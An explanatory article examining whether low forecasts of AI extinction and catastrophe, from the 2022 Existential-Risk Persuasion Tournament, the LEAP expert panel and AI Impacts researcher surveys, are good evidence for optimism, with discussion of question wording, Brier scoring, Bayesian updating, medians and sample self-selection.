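# Low forecasts of AI catastrophe from superforecasters and expert surveys as evidence for optimism

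## What does it mean to treat a low forecast as evidence?

Superforecasters are generalists with top records in past forecasting tournaments. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 of them how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction by 2100, as part of its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Their median answer was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI specialists in the same tournament. Some readers have concluded that the danger is probably small, because people who are unusually good at forecasting put it below 1%. The opening post of *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum ("xrisk" is short for existential risk), argues that the psychologist Philip Tetlock found superforecasters to be significantly better at prediction than specialists, and that everyone should therefore revise their views on AI.

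Low forecasts are about particular events, and the numbers mean little without the definitions of those events. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the thresholds that the XPT used. AI extinction means that AI causes human extinction or cuts the population below 5,000. AI catastrophe means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which at today's population is over 800 million people. The institute has kept the catastrophe threshold in its later surveys, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) specifies that more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period must be dead by the end of it.

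Neither definition covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. The philosopher Toby Ord's 10% estimate for AI is about "existential catastrophe", which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Hadshar points out that this is a strictly broader event with a later end date, so some of the gap between 10% and 0.38% exists because the estimates are about different things. Ezra Karger, an economist and one of the institute's research directors, said in an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that earlier writing used "AI risk" for anything from people being annoyed by AI to AI killing everyone, and that his team spent about six months on definitions before asking anybody for a number.

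### Where superforecasters come from

In 2005 Tetlock published a study in which even experts' predictions were only slightly better than chance. A few experts did show real foresight, and *Superforecasting* (Tetlock, 2015) reports on a decade of research into why. Much of that research took place in a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team called the Good Judgment Project. According to Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in a *Harvard Business Review* article also titled *Superforecasting*, the tournament involved more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions.

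At the end of the first year, the project created the superforecasters by putting its 60 best performers, about the top 2%, into five teams of twelve (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). In the second year they beat every other group by a wide margin, whereas they would have been expected to drift back towards the average if luck had produced their first-year scores.

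The measure was the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened, so that 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst score. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. For forecasts made in a question's last week, superforecasters averaged 0.07 and the ordinary teams 0.16. For forecasts made in the first week, when less information was available, superforecasters averaged 0.25 and the ordinary teams about 0.39.

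So the skill is real, but the word "superforecaster" can suggest more than the research found. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) points out that Tetlock named the top two percent of forecasters and did not discover a separate kind of person. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) attribute the project's win to talent-spotting, training against common biases, incentives for careful thinking in teams and markets, and algorithms for combining the answers.

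One of the questions, quoted by Mellers and colleagues, was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012. The first two years included 199 such questions, which were open for 102 days on average and never for much more than a year. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* adds that the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%. Superforecasters therefore earned their reputation by distinguishing 30% events from 60% events a few months ahead, on topics that a diligent person could follow in the news.

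### Reasons and numbers

A forecaster can supply both a probability and the facts and arguments behind it. The two are easy to confuse, but the inference from low forecasts treats the probability itself as evidence.

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a lump is almost certainly harmless. If the patient has seen no test results, the doctor's opinion is very informative, because it reflects a scan, a biopsy and an examination that the patient knows nothing about. But if the patient is a pathologist who has seen the full results, the opinion may add nothing. The patient already has the evidence that persuaded the doctor, so treating the opinion as a further reason for calm would count that evidence twice.

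Most real cases fall between these. A patient can read the same printout as the doctor and still learn from the doctor's opinion, because the doctor has seen thousands of printouts and knows which oddities matter. The opinion is then evidence about how to weigh the reasons, even though it adds no new facts. Philosophers say that reasons "screen off" an opinion when someone who already knows the reasons should not change their view on learning the opinion.

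The reasons behind low forecasts of AI extinction are largely public. XPT teams wrote theirs down, and Hadshar's summary includes the difficulty of reaching millions of people in remote places and the likelihood that humans would defend themselves. Someone who has read these arguments and found them weak has to decide whether the 0.38% forecast is still evidence of low risk. It would be if superforecasters are better than the reader at weighing such arguments, as a doctor is better at reading scans.

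### How much an opinion should move someone

The doctor's case also shows how to put a size on this. It is easiest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false: a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes's rule joins the two:

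odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose 10 in every 100 patients with a certain kind of lump have cancer. Their doctor's files show that the doctor told 2 of those 10, and 81 of the 90 without cancer, that the lump was harmless. The hypothesis is that a patient has cancer, and the observation is that the doctor said "harmless". The likelihood ratio is 2/10 divided by 81/90, or about 0.22. This lowers the odds of cancer from 1:9 to 2:81, a probability of about 2.4%. Counting patients gives the same answer, since 2 of the 83 who were told "harmless" have cancer.

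A second doctor tells every patient that the lump is harmless. This doctor is right about 90% of patients, but the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so a reassured patient should still put the chance of a harmful lump at 10%. A reassuring opinion is worth having when the doctor would probably have said something else if the news were bad.

We can likewise ask how likely the superforecasters were to give a figure under 1% if AI is on course to kill everyone this century, and how likely if it isn't. If good forecasters would notice a grave danger and raise their numbers, the low figure has a likelihood ratio well below 1, but if they would say "under 1%" about almost any unprecedented disaster, the ratio is close to 1. The doctor's ratio can be worked out from files, but no such files exist for human extinction, so the superforecasters' ratio is itself a judgement.

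Under the rule, a person can also change their estimate in response to a forecast without adopting it. Someone who starts at 10% and gives the superforecasters' opinion the same weight as the first doctor's ends up at about 2.4%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

People's estimates of a risk apparently depend on whether they are asked for percentages or odds. Replies in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* point to a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, in which respondents put the risk of extinction at 5% when asked in percentages and at 1 in 15 million when asked in odds. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected the effect to be smaller among superforecasters, who are used to thinking in probabilities, and among experts, who mostly arrived with settled views. That seems likely, but the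 public's two estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million, so even a much smaller effect could still matter.

### Why the headline figure is a median

The 0.38% is a median, the middle forecast when all the forecasts are ranked from lowest to highest. Researchers prefer the median to the average for estimates like these because they are badly skewed. None can be below zero, most are close to it, and a few are very large. For example, five invented forecasts of 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 2% and 30% have a median of 0.4% and an average of 6.5%. That average is more than three times the second-highest forecast and comes almost entirely from the 30% forecast.

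The median describes the typical forecaster well, but it is a poor guide to how worried the most worried forecasters are. If the 30% forecast were 90%, the median would stay the same. A narrow margin of error around a median can also mislead. As a commenter on the institute's announcement explained, the margin reflects uncertainty about the middle forecast and leaves out how unsure each forecaster is. Eighty people who are all very unsure can still produce a median with a narrow margin of error.

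### The case for taking the low estimates seriously

The argument for trusting superforecasters starts from calibration. When calibrated forecasters give events a 20% chance, those events happen about 20% of the time. Few people have shown this skill when tested, but superforecasters have, on hundreds of questions across many unrelated topics. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they held their accuracy two years in a row. Someone who has to rely on another person's judgement about an unfamiliar danger could reasonably start with people who have done well on such tests.

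Superforecasters also have no stake in the field. One contributor to the forum thread argues that AI safety researchers have jobs and standing that depend on the risk being high, and that people who overestimate the risk are more likely to enter the field. Others object that the point about incentives is too easy to reverse, since AI developers gain from playing down the risk. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to superforecasters, who are neither developers nor safety researchers. Recruitment may even have skewed the sample towards people who were more worried about AI. Karger recalled three superforecasters who turned down the tournament because they thought the experts were wrong and the questions not worth their time.

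Agreement among the forecasters is another reason to take a low forecast seriously. The 0.38% figure is the median of a group whose members gave their final answers after months of exchanging arguments with specialists who were trying to persuade them. One clever person might miss an obvious danger, but it is harder to believe that dozens of careful people, with money on offer for accuracy, all did.

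### The case against

Superforecasters earned this trust through accuracy "over short time horizons", as the Forecasting Research Institute describes it. One commenter under the institute's announcement, citing the full report, puts those horizons at zero to two years, while the extinction question runs for 78. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the XPT, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events. For advanced AI, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the RAND research organisation, that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration.

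Low probabilities make this worse, because the scoring that identified superforecasters barely distinguishes between them. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 3% earns a Brier score of 0.0018 and a forecast of 0.38% earns about 0.00003. That gap is under 0.002, while superforecasters beat ordinary teams by 0.09 or more. The lower forecast also scores better until the event occurs, so a forecaster could score well by giving every rare event a very low probability. Karger told Rodriguez that if people forecast a batch of extremely rare events, most likely none will happen, and nobody will learn whose forecasts were right.

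Even the claim that superforecasters outdo specialists is less certain than the forum post assumes. According to a reply in the thread, the study usually cited for it combined the superforecasters' answers with the Good Judgment Project's own algorithm, but combined the professionals' answers with a thinly traded prediction market. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well.

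A consensus among eighty people is strong evidence if each looked into the matter separately, but if they all rely on one argument, such as that no new technology has yet wiped out humanity, it is worth little more than that argument. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a relatively small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Forecasters with strong records also don't all agree. Several people in *Are very low p(doom) estimates epistemically justifiable*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, mention Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record that gives much higher estimates of AI risk. Another contributor suspects that superforecasters who give very low figures are not really answering the question.

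Most of these complaints apply equally to the specialists' 3%. The specialists have no record on extinction either, and they may also share arguments with one another: 42% of the XPT's experts, against 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. Finding faults in the low forecast doesn't show that the higher one is right. Choosing a number between the two is no safer because, as Karger stressed, the truth may not lie between them.

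## What did the 2022 tournament ask, and what did it find?

Tetlock and Karger applied for the grant that became the XPT in the summer of 2021. Ord's 10% for AI comes from a table of risks in *The Precipice*, which was then recent and widely cited. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the table held one person's forecasts about several fields, with no systematic survey to compare it with. He and Tetlock wanted many specialists and superforecasters to answer the same questions about AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers.

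The tournament had 169 participants. Williams, in a Forecasting Research Institute post on the results, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar and the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverse these numbers, which is where the figure of 80 superforecasters comes from. The reversal must be a slip, because Hadshar also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change in universities, companies and think tanks, and 32 of them specialised in AI.

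### Four rounds and two kinds of prize

The tournament had 59 questions, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether faster science is worth its dangers. Every participant had to answer the questions about the main risks, such as the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Participants also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost by 2024. The institute put questions about engineered and natural pathogens in a separate survey because its funders worried that discussing them could spread dangerous information.

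In the first round, participants forecast alone. The organisers then put them into online teams, with superforecasters in some and experts from every field in others, and asked them to revise their forecasts. In the third round, each superforecaster team merged with an expert team, so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the last round, participants looked at other teams' forecasts and could update their own once more. Throughout the tournament, they wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

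The institute offered forecasters money for both accuracy and persuasion. It set aside part of its grant for accuracy bonuses on the short-run questions, to be paid in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters the highest expected payment when they report what they really believe. For persuasion, it paid cash prizes to the forecasters whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

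Neither prize works well for a question about 2100, because few people will think harder today for $10 payable in 78 years. The institute used reciprocal scoring for the distant dates, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. It also asked participants for their own probabilities with no reward attached, and Karger said the published results rely mainly on these unrewarded answers. So nobody's payment depended directly on whether their own extinction forecast for 2100 was right.

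### The gap between the groups

The table gives the final median forecasts for AI reported by Hadshar. They come from 88 superforecasters and a group of AI experts (30 for catastrophe, 29 for extinction). The last column divides the experts' median by the superforecasters' median.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
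| AI catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| AI catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| AI extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| AI extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| AI extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The experts are always more worried than the superforecasters, but how much more depends heavily on the date. Superforecasters put nearly all of their extinction risk after 2050. Their figure for 2050 is about 8% of their figure for 2100, while for the experts it is 37%. This fits when each group expected advanced AI, which the tournament defined by a long list of capabilities. Karger reported that the experts' forecast for its arrival was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. A typical expert therefore expected advanced AI to have existed for four years by 2050, while a typical superforecaster expected it to be still ten years away. A person who expects advanced AI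 in 2060 will give a very low extinction figure for 2050 even if they think the technology is dangerous.

Timing doesn't explain the whole gap. In a later survey where both groups were told to assume human-level AI by 2070, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters'. The groups also disagreed about how much advanced AI would change the world once it existed. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger thought this was an important part of the disagreement about risk. Someone can expect very capable AI and also expect regulators and businesses to absorb it gradually.

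The growth forecasts also show how rough such small figures are. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a survey after the tournament in which superforecasters gave growth of that kind a 3.75% chance by 2070, and experts gave it 16%. The superforecasters' figure for 2070 is higher than their figure for 2100, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Different sets of people answered the two surveys, which may explain this, but readers shouldn't put much weight on a difference of one percentage point between forecasts this small.

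The ratio between the groups' forecasts also depends on whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction. Dividing a group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how likely its members thought an AI catastrophe would be to kill nearly everyone, though the middle forecaster may differ between the two questions. For 2100, the result is about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts, so the groups are fairly close on how bad an AI catastrophe would be and mostly disagree about whether one will happen. For 2050, it is 4% for superforecasters and 22% for experts, so they also disagree about how bad it would be. The two disagreements multiply, which is why the ratio for 2050 rises from 7 for catastrophe to 37 for extinction.

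The largest ratio in the table, 200, probably means the least. It compares one chance in a million with one in 5,000, and both groups thought extinction by 2030 was almost out of the question. The public survey, in which estimates of extinction fell sharply when people answered in odds, gives a reason to be wary of numbers this small. Those who answered in odds also saw a list of eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities. When the researchers later removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. These people may have been sure that extinction was very unlikely, but they had no particular number in mind. The same may be true of some superforecasters and experts who had to choose between 0.01% and 0.0001%.

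Karger pointed out that whether ratios or percentage points matter more depends on how someone uses the forecasts. If a person multiplies the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, the result is eight times as large with the experts' extinction figure for 2100 as with the superforecasters'. But a government that wants to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe this century below 5% has already succeeded if the superforecasters' 2.13% is right, and has to cut the risk by more than half if the experts' 12% is right.

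### Disagreement within each group

The medians make the two groups look more uniform than they were. Hadshar reports that the 78 superforecasters who filled in a survey after the tournament had a median tournament forecast of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all 88. Removing ten people from a ranking of 88 can shift its middle by at most five places. So people about five places apart differed by a factor of 1.7 even near the middle, where one would expect forecasts to be close together. The experts' median also varied, from 2% for the 21 who answered the closing survey to 3% for all 29.

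Some of the AI experts were less worried than the typical superforecaster. Hadshar gives separate medians for the fifth of each group who were best at predicting other people's answers. The five AI experts in this subgroup had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, so at least three of them gave 0.24% or less, below the median of 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. The 16 superforecasters in the equivalent subgroup had a median of 0.088%. These figures don't show whether people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers are also more accurate about AI.

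### AI compared with other dangers

Participants in the tournament forecast several risks in the same format, so their answers show whether the superforecasters were dismissive of AI in particular. The figures below are medians for 2100. The experts in each row are specialists in that risk, except in the last row, which covers all the experts.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
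|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | about 0.5% |
| Any cause | 9% | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. The rough division used earlier implies that they gave a nuclear catastrophe less than a 2% chance of ending in extinction, and an AI catastrophe about an 18% chance. Like the experts, they rated AI the largest single extinction risk on the list.

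The Forecasting Research Institute says that superforecasters and experts were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. But the ratios are similar, with the experts' extinction estimate about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. The gap in percentage points is much wider for AI mainly because the AI experts gave a higher estimate than the nuclear experts did.

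The superforecasters and the experts agreed about some risks. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%. Asteroids have left a record going back millions of years, from which anyone can work out a rate. Nuclear war and AI have no comparable record, and the two groups disagreed about both. Karger had wondered beforehand whether experts would be more worried about every danger, perhaps because they handle small probabilities badly. The agreement on natural causes counts against that. It makes it less likely that the experts' higher figure for AI comes only from a habit of inflating small numbers, though it doesn't show which group was right about AI.

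Participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risk. One possible reason is that people have a general view of how fragile the world is and apply it to every risk they are asked about. Another is that some people expect AI to make biological and nuclear disasters more likely, so that one belief would raise all their estimates. Karger said that the tournament could not distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, a forecaster's estimate of AI risk, whether 30% or 0.1%, partly reflects how fragile they think the world is.

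Compared with Ord, the superforecasters were most sceptical about engineered pathogens and AI. Ord gives nuclear war a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century, close to the superforecasters' 0.074% for extinction. Their AI figure was about 26 times lower than his, and their figure for engineered pathogens was about 330 times lower (0.01% against 3.3%), although that 0.01% comes from the separate survey. Ord's broader definition explains some of the difference. Ord's AI figure is 100 times his nuclear one, while the superforecasters' is five times theirs. Hadshar's claim that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the relative sizes of the risks from AI, nuclear war and natural disasters therefore doesn't hold for AI.

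### What the low forecasters would fund

In surveys before and after the tournament, the institute asked participants how they would divide three resources among the different risks: an extra $10,000 to spend on avoiding existential risk, 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything to prevent catastrophes. Hadshar reports that AI received the largest share in eleven of the twelve sets of answers (two groups answering three questions in two surveys). The exception was the superforecasters' division of the $50 billion after the tournament, when they put nuclear risk first and AI second.

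Hadshar's explanation is that superforecasters saw AI as short of funding. Governments have spent heavily on nuclear security for decades, so another $10,000 there will change little, while the same sum might pay for work on AI that nobody else is doing. If nothing had yet been spent on any risk, the basic work on nuclear security would still need funding, and AI would lose the advantage of being more neglected.

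The wording of the questions may have contributed too. The $10,000 was for avoiding existential risk, and the $50 billion was for avoiding catastrophic risk. Superforecasters ranked AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction but below it as a cause of catastrophe, so anyone who gave the most money to the most likely danger would have changed their answer between the two questions. But this can't be the full explanation, because superforecasters had put AI first on the $50 billion question before the tournament began.

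Either way, people who thought AI had less than a 1% chance of ending humanity wanted more of the next dollar spent on reducing the risk from AI than on any other danger on the list. This is consistent with their low forecasts. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of around 30 million lives, before counting future generations. The experts' 3% amounts to 240 million. Both losses are enormous, so the case for spending a little more on prevention depends more on whether the money would reduce the risk than on which forecast is correct.

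These answers are limited evidence of concern. The money in the questions was already set aside for preventing disasters, so participants never had to choose between AI safety and, for example, malaria treatment. They showed which catastrophe they would work on first, but someone could do that and still think the world spends too much on preventing all of them.

Forecasters who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely by 2100 may still think bad outcomes from AI are fairly likely over a longer period. In a follow-up study by the institute, a group of sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the same group gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years, including extinction and the loss of at least half the population. The study's worried group gave 40%.

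The difference between 0.38% and 3% can still determine an expensive decision. Rodriguez, who had also interviewed Clancy, said the conclusions of the study on faster science depended heavily on whether it used the superforecasters' figures or the experts'. Karger advised trying a decision with both numbers to see whether the answer changes. Funding another safety researcher might well look sensible at either figure, while halting a profitable technology for ten years might look sensible only at the higher one.

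## What do surveys of AI researchers and later expert panels say?

The XPT's forecasts from AI experts came from about 30 people and were made before ChatGPT's release. Larger groups have since answered similar questions, most recently the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Panellists explain their forecasts in writing, and the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

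In the panel's ninth survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe, with the same threshold of more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. The median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The institute also asked for estimates assuming slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

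| Median expert estimate of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference between the slow and rapid scenarios as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelvefold. So two people could agree about how dangerous AI would be in each scenario and still give 2% and 10%, because one expects slow progress and the other rapid. Forecasters have tended to expect too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. If forecasters keep underestimating progress, the bottom row of the table matters more than the middle one.

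The panel's expectations of AI's impact have risen. In the first survey, 38% of experts thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century". By the eighth, 53% of the same experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Over the same period, the most common choice among superforecasters moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

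LEAP's experts are less worried than the XPT's AI experts, who gave a catastrophe a 5% chance by 2050 and 12% by 2100, both more than twice LEAP's figures. The two groups contain different people, and many of the XPT's experts had links to effective altruism, so the gap may not reflect anyone changing their mind. For 2030 the forecasts are close (0.35% for the XPT and 0.3% for LEAP), even though the XPT's experts were forecasting about eight years ahead and LEAP's only four and a half. This implies that LEAP's experts saw more risk per year over the period to 2030, but the comparison is weak evidence because the probabilities are so small.

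The experts also disagree widely, which the medians don't show. Sarma and colleagues cite a LEAP question from 2025 about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the probability at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd.

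### Smaller disasters

The main text of the institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for catastrophe, but it includes the superforecasters' answer about a smaller disaster. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Both superforecasters and experts thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035. They most often expected it to result from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

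So superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about this kind of harm. A general habit of dismissing danger from AI therefore doesn't explain their low forecasts for extinction.

The experts thought the smaller disaster was about 31 times as likely as the catastrophe by 2050. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. Much of their disagreement was about whether harm would ever reach a tenth of humanity, and some expected earlier disasters to lead to protective rules. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some of the estimates are therefore low partly because the forecasters expected governments to act, which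 undermines using them to argue that governments needn't.

Experts also attribute a large part of the total risk of catastrophe to AI. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one from AI. The institute calculated AI's share of the risk for each expert, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

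### The surveys of conference authors

LEAP chose its panel of experts, whereas AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has tried to reach everybody who publishes at the leading AI conferences. It ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions. The 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), produced the most widely quoted number in the debate. It drew answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading venues.

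Grace, in *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, sets out how it asked about extinction. The survey team randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question:

- the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"
- the probability that human inability to control future AI systems will cause the same outcome
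- the probability that AI advances will cause it within the next 100 years

The median answers to the three versions of the extinction question were 5%, 10% and 5%. Everyone also answered a separate question about how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be, and the median chance given to an extremely bad outcome was 5%. The averages were higher, at about 9% for extremely bad outcomes and 16.2% for the first version of the extinction question, which a few very large answers could explain.

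The second version's median was twice as high as the first's, even though it describes a narrower event and should have a lower probability. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could end in extinction. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but both groups were random samples of the same population.

The medians probably differ partly because people answer in round numbers. Grace and colleagues report that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. When 51.4% of a group answer 10% or more, the median is at least 10%, but if a few had answered 5% instead, it could have dropped to 5%. Medians of 5% and 10% can therefore describe groups with fairly similar opinions, and neither shows that four or five in every ten researchers answered 10% or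 more.

The stability of the result is also a little suspicious. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. That is a large shift for one year, and LEAP's experts clearly think that speed affects risk. But the medians for the extinction questions that appeared in both surveys did not change. There are innocent explanations. Two of the three versions have no deadline, so an earlier arrival needn't change the answer, and round numbers may hide small shifts. But many respondents may also use 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", and would have given that answer whatever had happened in AI that year. If so, the figure is weak evidence for either optimism or pessimism.

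For its latest survey, AI Impacts questioned more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved math problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, which now looks 28 years too late. This shows that many of them were picturing much slower progress in AI when they estimated the danger, though it doesn't show that their estimates are too low.

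Researchers' views on policy may be shifting as well. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This preference can't be turned into a probability, because a researcher who puts the risk at 2% might want a slowdown, while one who puts it at 20% might oppose it because they think it would only hand the lead to someone less careful.

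### How much depends on who is asked

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk surveyed the expected attendees. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question did not limit the cause to AI, although AI was the summit's main subject. The respondents were well informed, but someone who studied AI risk and put it at 0.1% would be unlikely to make a career of it, and so unlikely to be invited.

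Self-selection can be even stronger among people attending a public event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of attendees at Harvard University, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts survey. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to who chose to attend, but they also point to changes in the wording, the use of bands instead of free answers, and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

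Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those at universities were more sceptical than those at the leading companies that automation would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. Either group could be the biased one, because company researchers see unreleased systems but also work somewhere that attracts people who expect AI to become very powerful. Sarma and colleagues similarly worry that expert surveys in general may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

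The table shows how different the questions are as well as the people.

| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 5% |
| Conference authors, 2023 | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, by 2100 | 25% |

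The first two rows have the same number, but they don't confirm each other because they measure different outcomes. Only LEAP would count a war fought with AI weapons that killed a billion people, while a future in which everyone lives comfortably under machines they can never overrule might count for AI Impacts but not for LEAP. Grace accepts that it is unclear how much of the 5% in the AI Impacts survey is for literal extinction, and thinks the share may be low because some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. One of the safety leaders likewise put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

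### Who answers when asked

AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and about 15% took part. One concern is that people who fear AI were more likely to respond. Grace replies that 15% is normal for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but rates fell as invitation lists grew, to around 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people.

A survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample, so the other checks matter more. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid respondents $50 each, which should have attracted some people without strong views. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to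 the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part to warn about AI, and their median estimate was also 5%.

This check is less informative about people who declined to take part because they found the subject silly. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one researcher who declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions are written from the viewpoint of people already worried about existential risk. Some, for example, ask respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at everything will eventually exist, which not every AI researcher accepts.

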